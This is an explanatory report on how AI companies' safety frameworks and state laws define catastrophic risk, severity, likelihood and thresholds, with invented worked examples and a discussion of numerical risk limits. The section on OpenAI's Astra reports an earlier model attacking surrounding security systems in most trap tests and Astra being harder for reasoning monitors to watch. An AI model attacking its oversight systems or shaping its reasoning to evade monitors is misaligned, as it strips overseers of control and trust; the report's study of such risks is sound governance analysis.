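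The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to keep its probability terms from being misread by officially defining them. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability of more than 90% and "very unlikely" meant less than 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the definitions worked by asking 223 people to read sentences from the report and estimate the probabilities that the terms conveyed. Some participants saw only the words, others could also consult the panel's definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed in each sentence.

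People tended to read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Even participants who could consult the definitions often departed from them. Estimates matched the definitions better when the numerical range was printed beside the term. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

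People may misread a familiar word because they already have a meaning in mind and see no need to look it up. Official definitions also conflict. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of about 25% to 35%, but in the British government's risk register, a 30% chance receives the highest of the five likelihood scores.

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people gave higher probabilities to the same likelihood term when it described a more severe outcome. This is a particular problem for frontier safety frameworks, because they apply such terms to catastrophes. If a reader's estimate of likelihood rises with the severity of the outcome, the term no longer expresses likelihood separately from severity.

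Anthropic could print a probability range beside each "unlikely" or "low" in its Risk Reports, which would show readers what the words mean and make successive reports easier to compare. The UN climate panel (IPCC) uses ranges that would be too coarse. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it includes both a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. Developers would need several bands below 1%, and would have to state the period each band applies to, such as a year.

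"Material" is even vaguer, because it has no standard range. California's law covers "material" risks and models that "materially contribute" to a disaster. In OpenAI's governance framework, a model that gives "material technical assistance" to cyberattacks using known methods can remain in the lowest tier. The two uses are compatible, since a model could help an attacker considerably without creating a material risk of $1 billion in damage. But an engineer who knew the word from OpenAI's tiers might not realise that a lawyer would treat it as a warning.

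### Attempts at a shared vocabulary

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have come closest to a shared vocabulary. They define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, so a developer can assess a scenario once for all three states. They copied one text, which was easier because they were all writing the same kind of law. The OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards are meant for many countries, but each country still decides what "serious" means.

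Companies have concentrated on narrower problems. Through the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and other developers are working on a shared understanding of how attackers could misuse models and where they would get stuck. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A "serious" jailbreak would then mean the same at one company as at another. Neither project would make a High model at OpenAI comparable with a Critical one at Google.

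Some of the differences are deliberate. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law because the framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices. OpenAI's incident response plan uses separate definitions, which the company says it "optimized for operational decision-making". This is reasonable because staff who discover a breach need a category that determines whom to alert, and a count of deaths would not help with that. If every document had to use California's definition, OpenAI might also stop working on dangers that no legislature had listed.

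That argument justifies different definitions, but not using the same word for all of them. It also doesn't explain why "severity" becomes "scale" within one document. Each company could fix much of this on its own. It could always write "Critical capability" in full, name the scoring system whenever it uses "severity" for software flaws, and publish a table matching its levels to those in the law and at other companies. OpenAI could also give the risk after safeguards its own set of levels, so that journalists could quote those instead of "High".

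## How does the way harm is added up change which capabilities trigger safeguards?

Two developers could agree on every definition and still guard against different dangers if they use different rules to combine intensity, breadth and likelihood into one decision. OpenAI requires a danger to meet all five of its conditions. Google has two thresholds for the size of the harm, and Anthropic has a threshold based on the speed of AI research rather than on any harm. Under each rule, some capabilities require strict safeguards while others that could hurt as many people do not.

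### Five conditions at once

OpenAI uses the five conditions to decide which capabilities belong in its Tracked Categories, the only categories with High and Critical thresholds. The table pairs each condition with a risk that seems to fail it. The first three examples are inferences from OpenAI's reasons for leaving a risk out, and the last two are invented.

| Condition | What OpenAI requires | A danger that seems to fail it |
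|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A model that copies itself and survives on its own, because OpenAI considers its account of that threat immature |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Nuclear weapons |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars | Persuasion |
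| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using the tools of 2021 | Email fraud at its 2021 volume and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | A slow loss of jobs that governments could offset |

When an analyst multiplies probability by harm, a huge death toll can make up for a small probability. OpenAI's list requires every condition to be met, so a high death toll can't make up for missing one. Likelihood also has almost no effect, because the "plausible" condition requires a causal path but sets no minimum probability. A disaster with a 1 in 10 chance per year and one with a 1 in 10 million chance per year could both meet that condition.

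OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked group in 2025, even though a nuclear explosion in a city would meet any definition of severe harm. It explained that basic design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The main problem is therefore that the risk is hard to measure, although the physical barriers also make it less plausible that a chatbot's help would lead to a bomb.

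OpenAI builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons and plans to consult the US government if a model shows it can provide such help. But its framework has no High or Critical level for nuclear work, so no test result in this area automatically holds back a release. That is odd for a framework about the worst harms, although a threshold that OpenAI's staff could not legally test would not hold back a release either.

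Persuasion did not meet OpenAI's severity requirement. If an AI campaign nudged 50 million voters slightly towards one candidate, the harm would be very broad but would probably not count at all under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

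The fifth condition excludes most slow and diffuse harm. If chatbots made 100 million people a little lonelier over ten years, few would feel the change as it happened, and companies could still redesign the chatbots. OpenAI does not explain why it included this condition, but the obvious reason is that a slow harm leaves time for others to respond. However, a slow harm can become irreversible while people argue about whether it exists, and it would then meet the condition too late for safeguards to prevent it.

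The size of the harm also affects what OpenAI tests within a category. Biological and chemical weapons share one category, and OpenAI intends to build safeguards against both. Because biological weapons could do more harm, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results to decide whether a model is High or Critical for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore be rated too low. The chemical attack it made possible might kill dozens of people, too few to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

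### Google's second bar

The lower of Google's two tiers for weapons applies if a model's help creates a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The upper tier requires "additional expected harm at severe scale".

The two phrases treat likelihood differently. Suppose a model created a 2% chance per year of a nerve agent attack that would kill 40 people. Most people would call that chance material, even though the expected toll is 0.8 deaths a year, which sounds negligible for such a weapon. The lower tier could therefore cover rare, medium-sized attacks that would seem trivial if judged by their expected toll.

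A model at the lower tier needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk, and approval from a governance body before external release. Google applies these steps "proportionately". Google sets early-warning "alert thresholds" only for the upper tier, so it has less notice that a model is approaching the lower one.

Google's framework has no lower tier for cyberattacks or manipulation. Its only cyber threshold concerns "high impact" attacks, so a model that helped criminals carry out thousands of small ones could stay below it even if the combined losses totaled billions of dollars. Google says it may add lower tiers for other risks as its analysis develops. Cyber would be a natural candidate, because criminals already carry out small attacks in large numbers.

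### Anthropic's threshold for speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research would trigger safeguards even if nobody could name a victim. As Anthropic defines it, there are two ways to meet it. In the first, models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI.
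- That pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), because yearly gains multiply.

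This definition does not include intensity or breadth. Anthropic's reason is that fast enough progress could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds, but they require different amounts of acceleration.

| Company | Acceleration needed | Can a forecast meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | No, but a "superhuman research-scientist agent" also meets the threshold |
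| Google, acceleration level | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | No, the model must already have caused it |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The company's staff could argue either way about whether it met Google's threshold as worded.

In the autumn of 2026, it became unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's newsletter article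 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

With Anthropic's illustrative ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. The danger would be unlikely to jump between those two figures. Evaluators could also agree that the risk was low but disagree about whether the threshold had been reached, because the threshold measures speed, not harm.

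Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was more confident, concluding from METR's public findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report. Outsiders had limited evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

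On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because only the first was about a particular model.

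There is a good argument for letting a forecast meet the threshold. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for them would strengthen its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The threshold triggers further work rather than a halt. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and systematically examine its models' alignment. It wants its own testers to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined.

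Some of the stricter duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. For example, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the company's overall pace can also meet the threshold, even if no particular model crosses it, so after the November decision it was unclear whether the duties for highly capable models had begun.

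Anthropic did slow down that month, though apparently for separate reasons. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. A speed limit fits a threshold for speed better than a filter on dangerous questions would, because it directly limits the pace of research.

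### Astra and the instruction to halt

A test of ability triggered the strictest safeguards for OpenAI's Astra model. When OpenAI first suspected in August 2026 that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, it tightened its security controls, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

After the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face breach, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, while some larger training runs for future versions of Astra waited longer. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. It announced that Astra was Critical four days later and released the model on 3 September.

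OpenAI based the rating on ability alone, without estimating how many people would misuse it. In one test of its ability to turn known browser flaws into attacks, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws.

The evidence for the safeguards was mostly about Astra's behaviour:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.
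- OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.
- OpenAI added monitors that can stop an unauthorised action, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI accepted that these protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. It also reported at release that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra had more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read.

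In August, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest. That pause was narrower than the one in its framework, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI can defend what it did. The instruction to halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had new controls in place and believed they were good enough. The instruction also requires a halt only until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards.

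The defence has two problems. First, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI met the condition for resuming work. The framework lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI's posts about Astra describe particular measures without setting a Critical standard that later models would also have to meet. Second, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it released Astra under the old text.

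Even so, the threshold led OpenAI to act within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. A rule based on expected harm might not have prompted such a quick response, because OpenAI would first have needed to show that attacks would probably cause a certain amount of damage. Staff could have argued for weeks about how many criminals would get access and how well their victims would defend themselves.

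### Five invented hazards

The differences between rules are easier to see when every rule is applied to the same list of dangers. The figures below are invented and represent the harm AI would add each year without further safeguards. In this example, nobody who survives is seriously injured, and all costs come from property damage. A dash marks costs that the example leaves out.

| Invented hazard | How often | Harm in one event | Expected deaths per year | Expected cost per year |
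|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack | 0.1% chance per year | 100,000 deaths | 100 | – |
| Small cyberattacks | 5,000 per year | $500,000 | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| Grid attack | 1% chance per year | 60 deaths and $5 billion | 0.6 | $50 million |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | 300 per year | 1 death | 300 | – |
| Chemical attack | 2% chance per year | 40 deaths | 0.8 | – |

The next table applies five rules. The first uses California's figures of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in a single incident, but ignores the law's list of conduct. The second uses OpenAI's thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars, and also counts each event separately. The third keeps California's figures but adds up all the harm of one type in a year. The last two rank the hazards from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

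| Rule | Pathogen | Small cyberattacks | Grid | Chatbots | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Covered | – | Covered | – | – |
| Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Covered | – | – | – | – |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion in a year | Only in a year with an attack | Covered every year | Only in a year with an attack | Covered every year | – |
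| Expected deaths | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst case first | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The chatbot deaths have the highest expected toll, three times that of the pathogen attack, but they meet neither threshold for a single event. A developer that ranked hazards by expected deaths would start by testing how its model talks to suicidal users. A developer that used either single-event threshold would start with the model's advice on growing pathogens and might never apply the same procedure to its conversations with suicidal users.

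The lower threshold also covers the grid attack but not the chemical attack, although the chemical attack has a slightly higher expected death toll. The grid attack qualifies because it kills 60 people at once, while the chemical attack falls 11 victims short. If the chemical attack also seriously injured 11 people, as a real gas attack easily could, it would meet California's threshold.

Expected deaths can't fairly rank the small cyberattacks, which kill nobody but cost $2.5 billion a year. Comparing them with the other harms requires putting a dollar value on a death. The cyberattacks outrank the 300 chatbot deaths if that value is less than about $8.3 million ($2.5 billion ÷ 300), and they outrank the pathogen attack if it is less than $25 million ($2.5 billion ÷ 100).

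| Value placed on one death | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Small cyberattacks, $2.5 billion | Chatbots, $1.5 billion | Pathogen, $0.5 billion |
| $20 million | Chatbots, $6 billion | Small cyberattacks, $2.5 billion | Pathogen, $2 billion |
| $100 million | Chatbots, $30 billion | Pathogen, $10 billion | Small cyberattacks, $2.5 billion |

If California's legislators considered their two figures equally bad, those figures imply a value of roughly $20 million. OpenAI's figures imply roughly $100 million on the same assumption. A company could therefore move cybercrime from first place to third by changing the value it uses, even if its estimates of the harm from each attack stayed the same.

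### The case for a bar

A threshold for harm from a single incident is easy to apply and keeps a catastrophe law from covering every popular product. If the law instead added up separate incidents over a year, a chatbot with a billion users would reach 51 victims by contributing to the death or serious injury of about 1 in 20 million of them. Cars and ladders would also exceed that threshold. Courts, product regulators and the police already deal with individual harms, but few institutions can cope with an attack that kills thousands of people in a week.

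It is unclear whether the small cyberattacks would count as one incident or many. If criminals carried out 2,001 of them in one weekend through the same software flaw, a lawyer could call them a single incident with losses of $1.0005 billion.

A bar as high as OpenAI's covers only one of the five hazards in the example, but that hazard, the pathogen attack, accounts for 100 of the 101.4 expected deaths from the three rare attacks, or about 99%. If a company has only enough experts to build one set of very strong safeguards against attackers, under a high bar they would work on the right hazard. Astra's release also showed that such safeguards inconvenience honest users, which is a reason to reserve them for the largest dangers. This argument for a high bar assumes that someone else at the company is dealing with the 300 deaths.

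OpenAI's definition could even cover those deaths if the company added them up over time. At 300 a year, the total would reach 2,100 after seven years, and the small cyberattacks would reach $200 billion after 80 years. Almost any lasting harm would eventually qualify this way, so the definition would need to set a time period to be usable.

### The case for a total or an average

A yearly total is most useful for measuring harm that is already happening. A company can check it against real cases, and it rises as more people use the product, which a capability test would not show. In this example, though, there is a 97% chance that none of the three rare attacks happens in a given year (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98), so last year's total would usually leave them out.

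Adding up harm also requires deciding what to subtract. A death linked to chatbots was not necessarily caused by one, and some people in distress may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to get help. If chatbots prevented 400 suicides a year and contributed to 300, they would save 100 lives on balance. A company should still try to prevent the 300, but making the chatbot refuse to talk to anyone in distress would be a mistake.

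Ranking hazards by expected deaths suits a planner who counts every death equally. This ranking uses both the size of a harm and its likelihood, unlike a threshold or a yearly record.

But ranking hazards by expected deaths can give a different order from ranking safeguards by the lives they would save. Suppose a filter on biological questions would prevent 90% of pathogen attacks, and a change in how chatbots respond to distress would prevent 10% of the deaths linked to chatbots. The filter would save an expected 90 lives a year and the change would save 30. If they cost the same, the company should build the filter first, even though chatbots cause three times as many expected deaths as pathogen attacks.

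### Why rare catastrophes may deserve extra weight

Putting the worst case first reverses the order of the two deadliest hazards. The simplest of several arguments for that order gives catastrophes no special weight. The example assumes that every pathogen attack kills 100,000 people, but outbreaks vary enormously. If 1 attack in 100 started a pandemic that killed 50 million, that would add 500 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 0.01 × 50 million), and the pathogen's expected death toll would be about twice that of the chatbots. A planner who uses one typical death toll for each hazard will underestimate the hazards with the most extreme outcomes.

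People can also learn from frequent harms. After the first hundred deaths linked to chatbots, a company can study the conversations, change the model and see whether the number falls. The first pathogen attack would kill 100,000 people before anyone could learn from it. A harm that recurs 300 times a year may therefore become less frequent as companies respond, while the risk of a first attack remains until someone acts in advance.

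A third defence is that deaths in a large disaster cause further harm, for example when hospitals turn away other patients or governments fall. Parfit's argument about human extinction is an extreme version of this defence.

One way to build this into a calculation is to raise the number of deaths in each event, *N*, to a power *k* slightly above 1. A hazard with probability *p* then scores:

p × Nᵏ

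With *k* = 1, the score is the expected number of deaths, which is 100 for the pathogen and 300 for the chatbot. With *k* = 1.1, the pathogen scores about 316 (0.001 × 100,000¹·¹), so each death in the attack counts as much as 3.2 separate deaths. The chatbot still scores 300, because each of its deaths happens separately and 1 raised to any power is 1. Raising *k* from 1 to 1.1 is therefore enough to rank the pathogen above the chatbot.

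The objection is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in an epidemic, so it seems unfair to count the first death as less than a third of the second. If large disasters overwhelm hospitals, an analyst can estimate the extra deaths there and add them to the toll. Also using a higher *k* would then count the same harm twice. Extra weight is therefore easiest to justify for consequences that nobody can include in the estimate, such as the collapse of a government.

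Another problem with a pure worst-case rule is that it ignores likelihood. It would rank a 1 in a billion chance of 100,000 deaths above 300 deaths that happen every year, so anyone who uses it needs a minimum likelihood below which a scenario does not count. OpenAI's conditions work roughly like this, with "severe" favouring the largest harms and "plausible" as the cut-off. But OpenAI defines "plausible" by a causal path and gives no probability, so a scenario with a 1 in a billion chance could still qualify.

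## Can likelihood be estimated well enough to set numerical limits?

Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often accidents may happen, and some researchers want AI companies to do the same. Such a limit works only if someone can estimate the likelihood of a disaster well enough to tell whether a model exceeds it. Estimates for AI catastrophes are still so uncertain that they can show this only for models whose risk is far above or below the limit.

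### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a plant "unacceptable" if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year, and "broadly acceptable" if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between two limits of this kind, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

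The British nuclear limit applies to the risk to any one person. For accidents that could kill many people, regularors often add a "societal" limit, which sets a lower permitted frequency for accidents with more deaths. Engineers draw this limit on the kind of curve Kaplan and Garrick described, which shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Unlike a risk matrix, the curve doesn't sort risks into bands, where a large risk and a small one can get the same rating.

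The British Health and Safety Commission's limits for transporting dangerous substances give two points on such a diagram. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the commission considered a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and 1 in a million acceptable. To draw a whole line, a regulator also has to choose a slope. In the simplest case, the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. If *F* is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, the upper limit is:

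F = 0.1 ÷ N

Suppose a railway carries chlorine. In 10,000 years of operation, its engineers would expect 50 small leaks that each kill 10 people, four larger leaks that each kill 100, and two ruptured tanks that each kill 1,000. They get the curve by taking a running total of the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accidents.

| Deaths in one accident | Expected accidents in 10,000 years | Upper limit | Lower limit |
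|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 56 | 100 | 1 |
| At least 100 | 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| At least 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |

The railway stays under the upper limit for the smaller accidents but has twice the permitted number of ruptures. If stronger tanks reduced the ruptures from 2 to 0.5, the three totals would be 54.5, 4.5 and 0.5. All three fall between the lower and upper limits, so the railway could operate but would still have to make any further improvement that it could make at reasonable cost.

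The slope shows how much extra weight a regulator gives to large disasters. It plays the same role as the power *k* in the formula *p × Nᵏ*, which can rank a rare pathogen attack above more frequent deaths. The railway's line uses *k* = 1. With *k* = 2 and the same limit at 1,000 deaths, the permitted frequency of an accident with 10,000 deaths would fall from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in a million.

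Regulators largely agree on the limit for the risk to one person, and many use 1 in a million per year, but their limits for disasters differ widely. The acceptable likelihood of a disaster that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The strictest figure comes from the Swiss environment office's rules for tunnels and fixed installations. An AI developer looking for a limit to copy could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

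### What makes those numbers possible

Even a long record without accidents is weak evidence that a disaster is very unlikely. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000, someone relying only on the record would need about 30,000 years without one (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty years without an AI catastrophe would show only that the yearly chance was probably below 14%, even if neither the models nor their users changed in that time.

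Aviation collects evidence much faster because thousands of similar aircraft fly at once. A fleet of 10,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million flight-hours annually. Even so, the fleet would have to fly for a century without a failure to show from its record alone that the failure rate is below one per billion flight-hours.

Engineers can get around this by estimating how often individual components fail. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours, this fleet will have about 300 failures a year, enough for a good estimate. If a crash requires two such components to fail in the same hour, and their failures are independent, the chance is 1 in 10 billion per hour. This calculation does not hold if both components depend on the same power supply, so engineers also have to look for causes that could disable both.

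An AI company could test its safeguards in a similar way. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 5% of what gets past the filter. Together they would miss 0.25%. But an attacker who finds a disguise that fools the filter will keep using it, and if it also fools the monitor, every request that uses it will get past both. Metal parts do not fail because of this kind of search for weaknesses, so their failure rates are a much better basis for a limit in aviation than safeguard failure rates are for a limit on deliberate misuse.

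Koessler and colleagues list further obstacles to estimating AI risk. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. The necessary information is also split between companies and governments, so neither can estimate the risk alone. A company knows what its model can do and how people use it, but intelligence agencies know more about how many people want to build a weapon and what resources they have.

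### A limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose stating how much added risk is too much. For example, a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

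A company can use a numerical risk limit directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and adding safeguards if the estimate exceeds the limit. Most other industries use risk limits this way. A company can also use the limit indirectly, to decide which capabilities should require safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide whether existing plants need new equipment.

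In the indirect method, the company chooses a limit, models how the harm could happen, and works out which AI capability would push the risk over the limit. The invented figures below cover five stages of an attack: having the idea, acquiring materials, growing the pathogen, preparing it for use, and releasing it.

| Stage | Chance of success without the AI model | With a model that helps in the laboratory |
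|---|---|---|
| Idea | 50% | 50% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% |
| Growth | 10% | 20% |
| Preparation | 10% | 20% |
| Release | 20% | 20% |
| All five | 0.02% | 0.08% |

If someone makes a serious attempt every two years, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 without the AI model and 4 in 10,000 with it, an increase of 3 in 10,000. A model that helped with growth but not preparation would increase it by only 1 in 10,000. If the company's limit is an increase of 2 in 10,000, it should therefore set its capability threshold at the point where a model can double the success rate in both laboratory stages. Testers could then check for that ability without estimating the number of terrorists each time.

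Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely on capability thresholds for most decisions and use risk limits mainly to help set those thresholds. The limits would not fully determine the thresholds, so a company could keep one that seemed too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. They also suggest comparing a model's estimated risk directly with the limit to decide when more scrutiny is needed. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than cancel the release.

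Some advocates of numerical limits argue that a limit is useful even when estimates are poor. Companies have a strong incentive to decide after the fact that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was accepting far more risk in one area than in another.

How a limit groups risks and what period it covers can matter as much as the number itself. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million. But an AI developer that divided its risks into ten categories and allowed 1 in 10,000 for each would be allowing about 1 in 1,000 overall. A yearly limit can also miss delayed harm,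 because someone might use a model this year to start work on a weapon that takes three years to build.

Someone also has to decide how much risk the benefits of AI can justify. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would suit AI badly, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never becomes revenue for the company whose model helped to make it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. The EU's Code of Practice has so far left the choice to each developer, who must write down the criteria for accepting a risk.

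### How much uncertainty a limit can tolerate

The estimate of 3 in 10,000 in the pathogen example depends on six uncertain numbers, one for the frequency of attempts and five for the stages. If experts are 90% confident that each number is right to within a factor of three, and their errors are independent, they can be 90% confident that the estimate is right to within a factor of about 15. That gives a range for the added risk of 0.2 to 44 in 10,000 per year, which includes the limit of 2 in 10,000. If a shared bias made the experts overestimate all six numbers threefold, the estimate would be 729 times too high (3⁶).

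A wide range can still settle a decision if all of it falls on one side of the limit. Here, the company could release the model if the limit were 1 in 100, but would need much stronger safeguards if it were 1 in a million. The invented pathogen attack, with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, would exceed the railway's upper limit by a factor of 1,000, so the decision would be the same even if the estimate were 100 times too high.

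In uncertain cases, a company could therefore require the top of the range, rather than its middle, to be below the limit. It would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, because narrowing the range could make a release possible. The rule would also delay some harmless models. In the pathogen example, the company would have to hold back the model even though its best estimate was only slightly over the limit and the true figure could be a tenth of it.

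Koessler and colleagues worry that a limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates with an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only the chance of acquiring the materials cannot easily steer the final figure. Separate assessors are also less likely to share a bias, which makes the smaller margin of error more realistic. Regulators could check the result or make their own estimate, but that would require a lot of expertise.

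### What the companies have written down

Few companies have tried to set such a limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest possible standard).

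Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

| What the graders looked for | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| A stated tolerance, at least in words | Meta, 75% | xAI 50%, Google DeepMind 10% |
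| A tolerance that combines severity and probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | No framework did this |
| A numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less | No framework had one |
| Reasons why the safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25% |
| A commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, 50% | Most others 25% or less |

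Google DeepMind scored only 10% for stating a risk tolerance because it left "severe harm" undefined. OpenAI defined severe harm with figures, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of it the company would accept. The missing probability matters more than the low overall scores, because a limit needs both a severity and a probability, as in the railway's table, and "thousands of deaths" gives only the severity.

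The scores measure what companies have written, not how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or fail to do what it promises, and that their criteria do not show whether a threshold is in the right place. A numerical limit also does not guarantee good practice. xAI earned 50% for stating its risk tolerance, partly because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but it scored 5% for how it treats risks, the lowest of the twelve companies.

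xAI also removed some of its figures. The draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. Whatever the reason for the change, a voluntary limit is weak if a company can delete it when a model crosses it.

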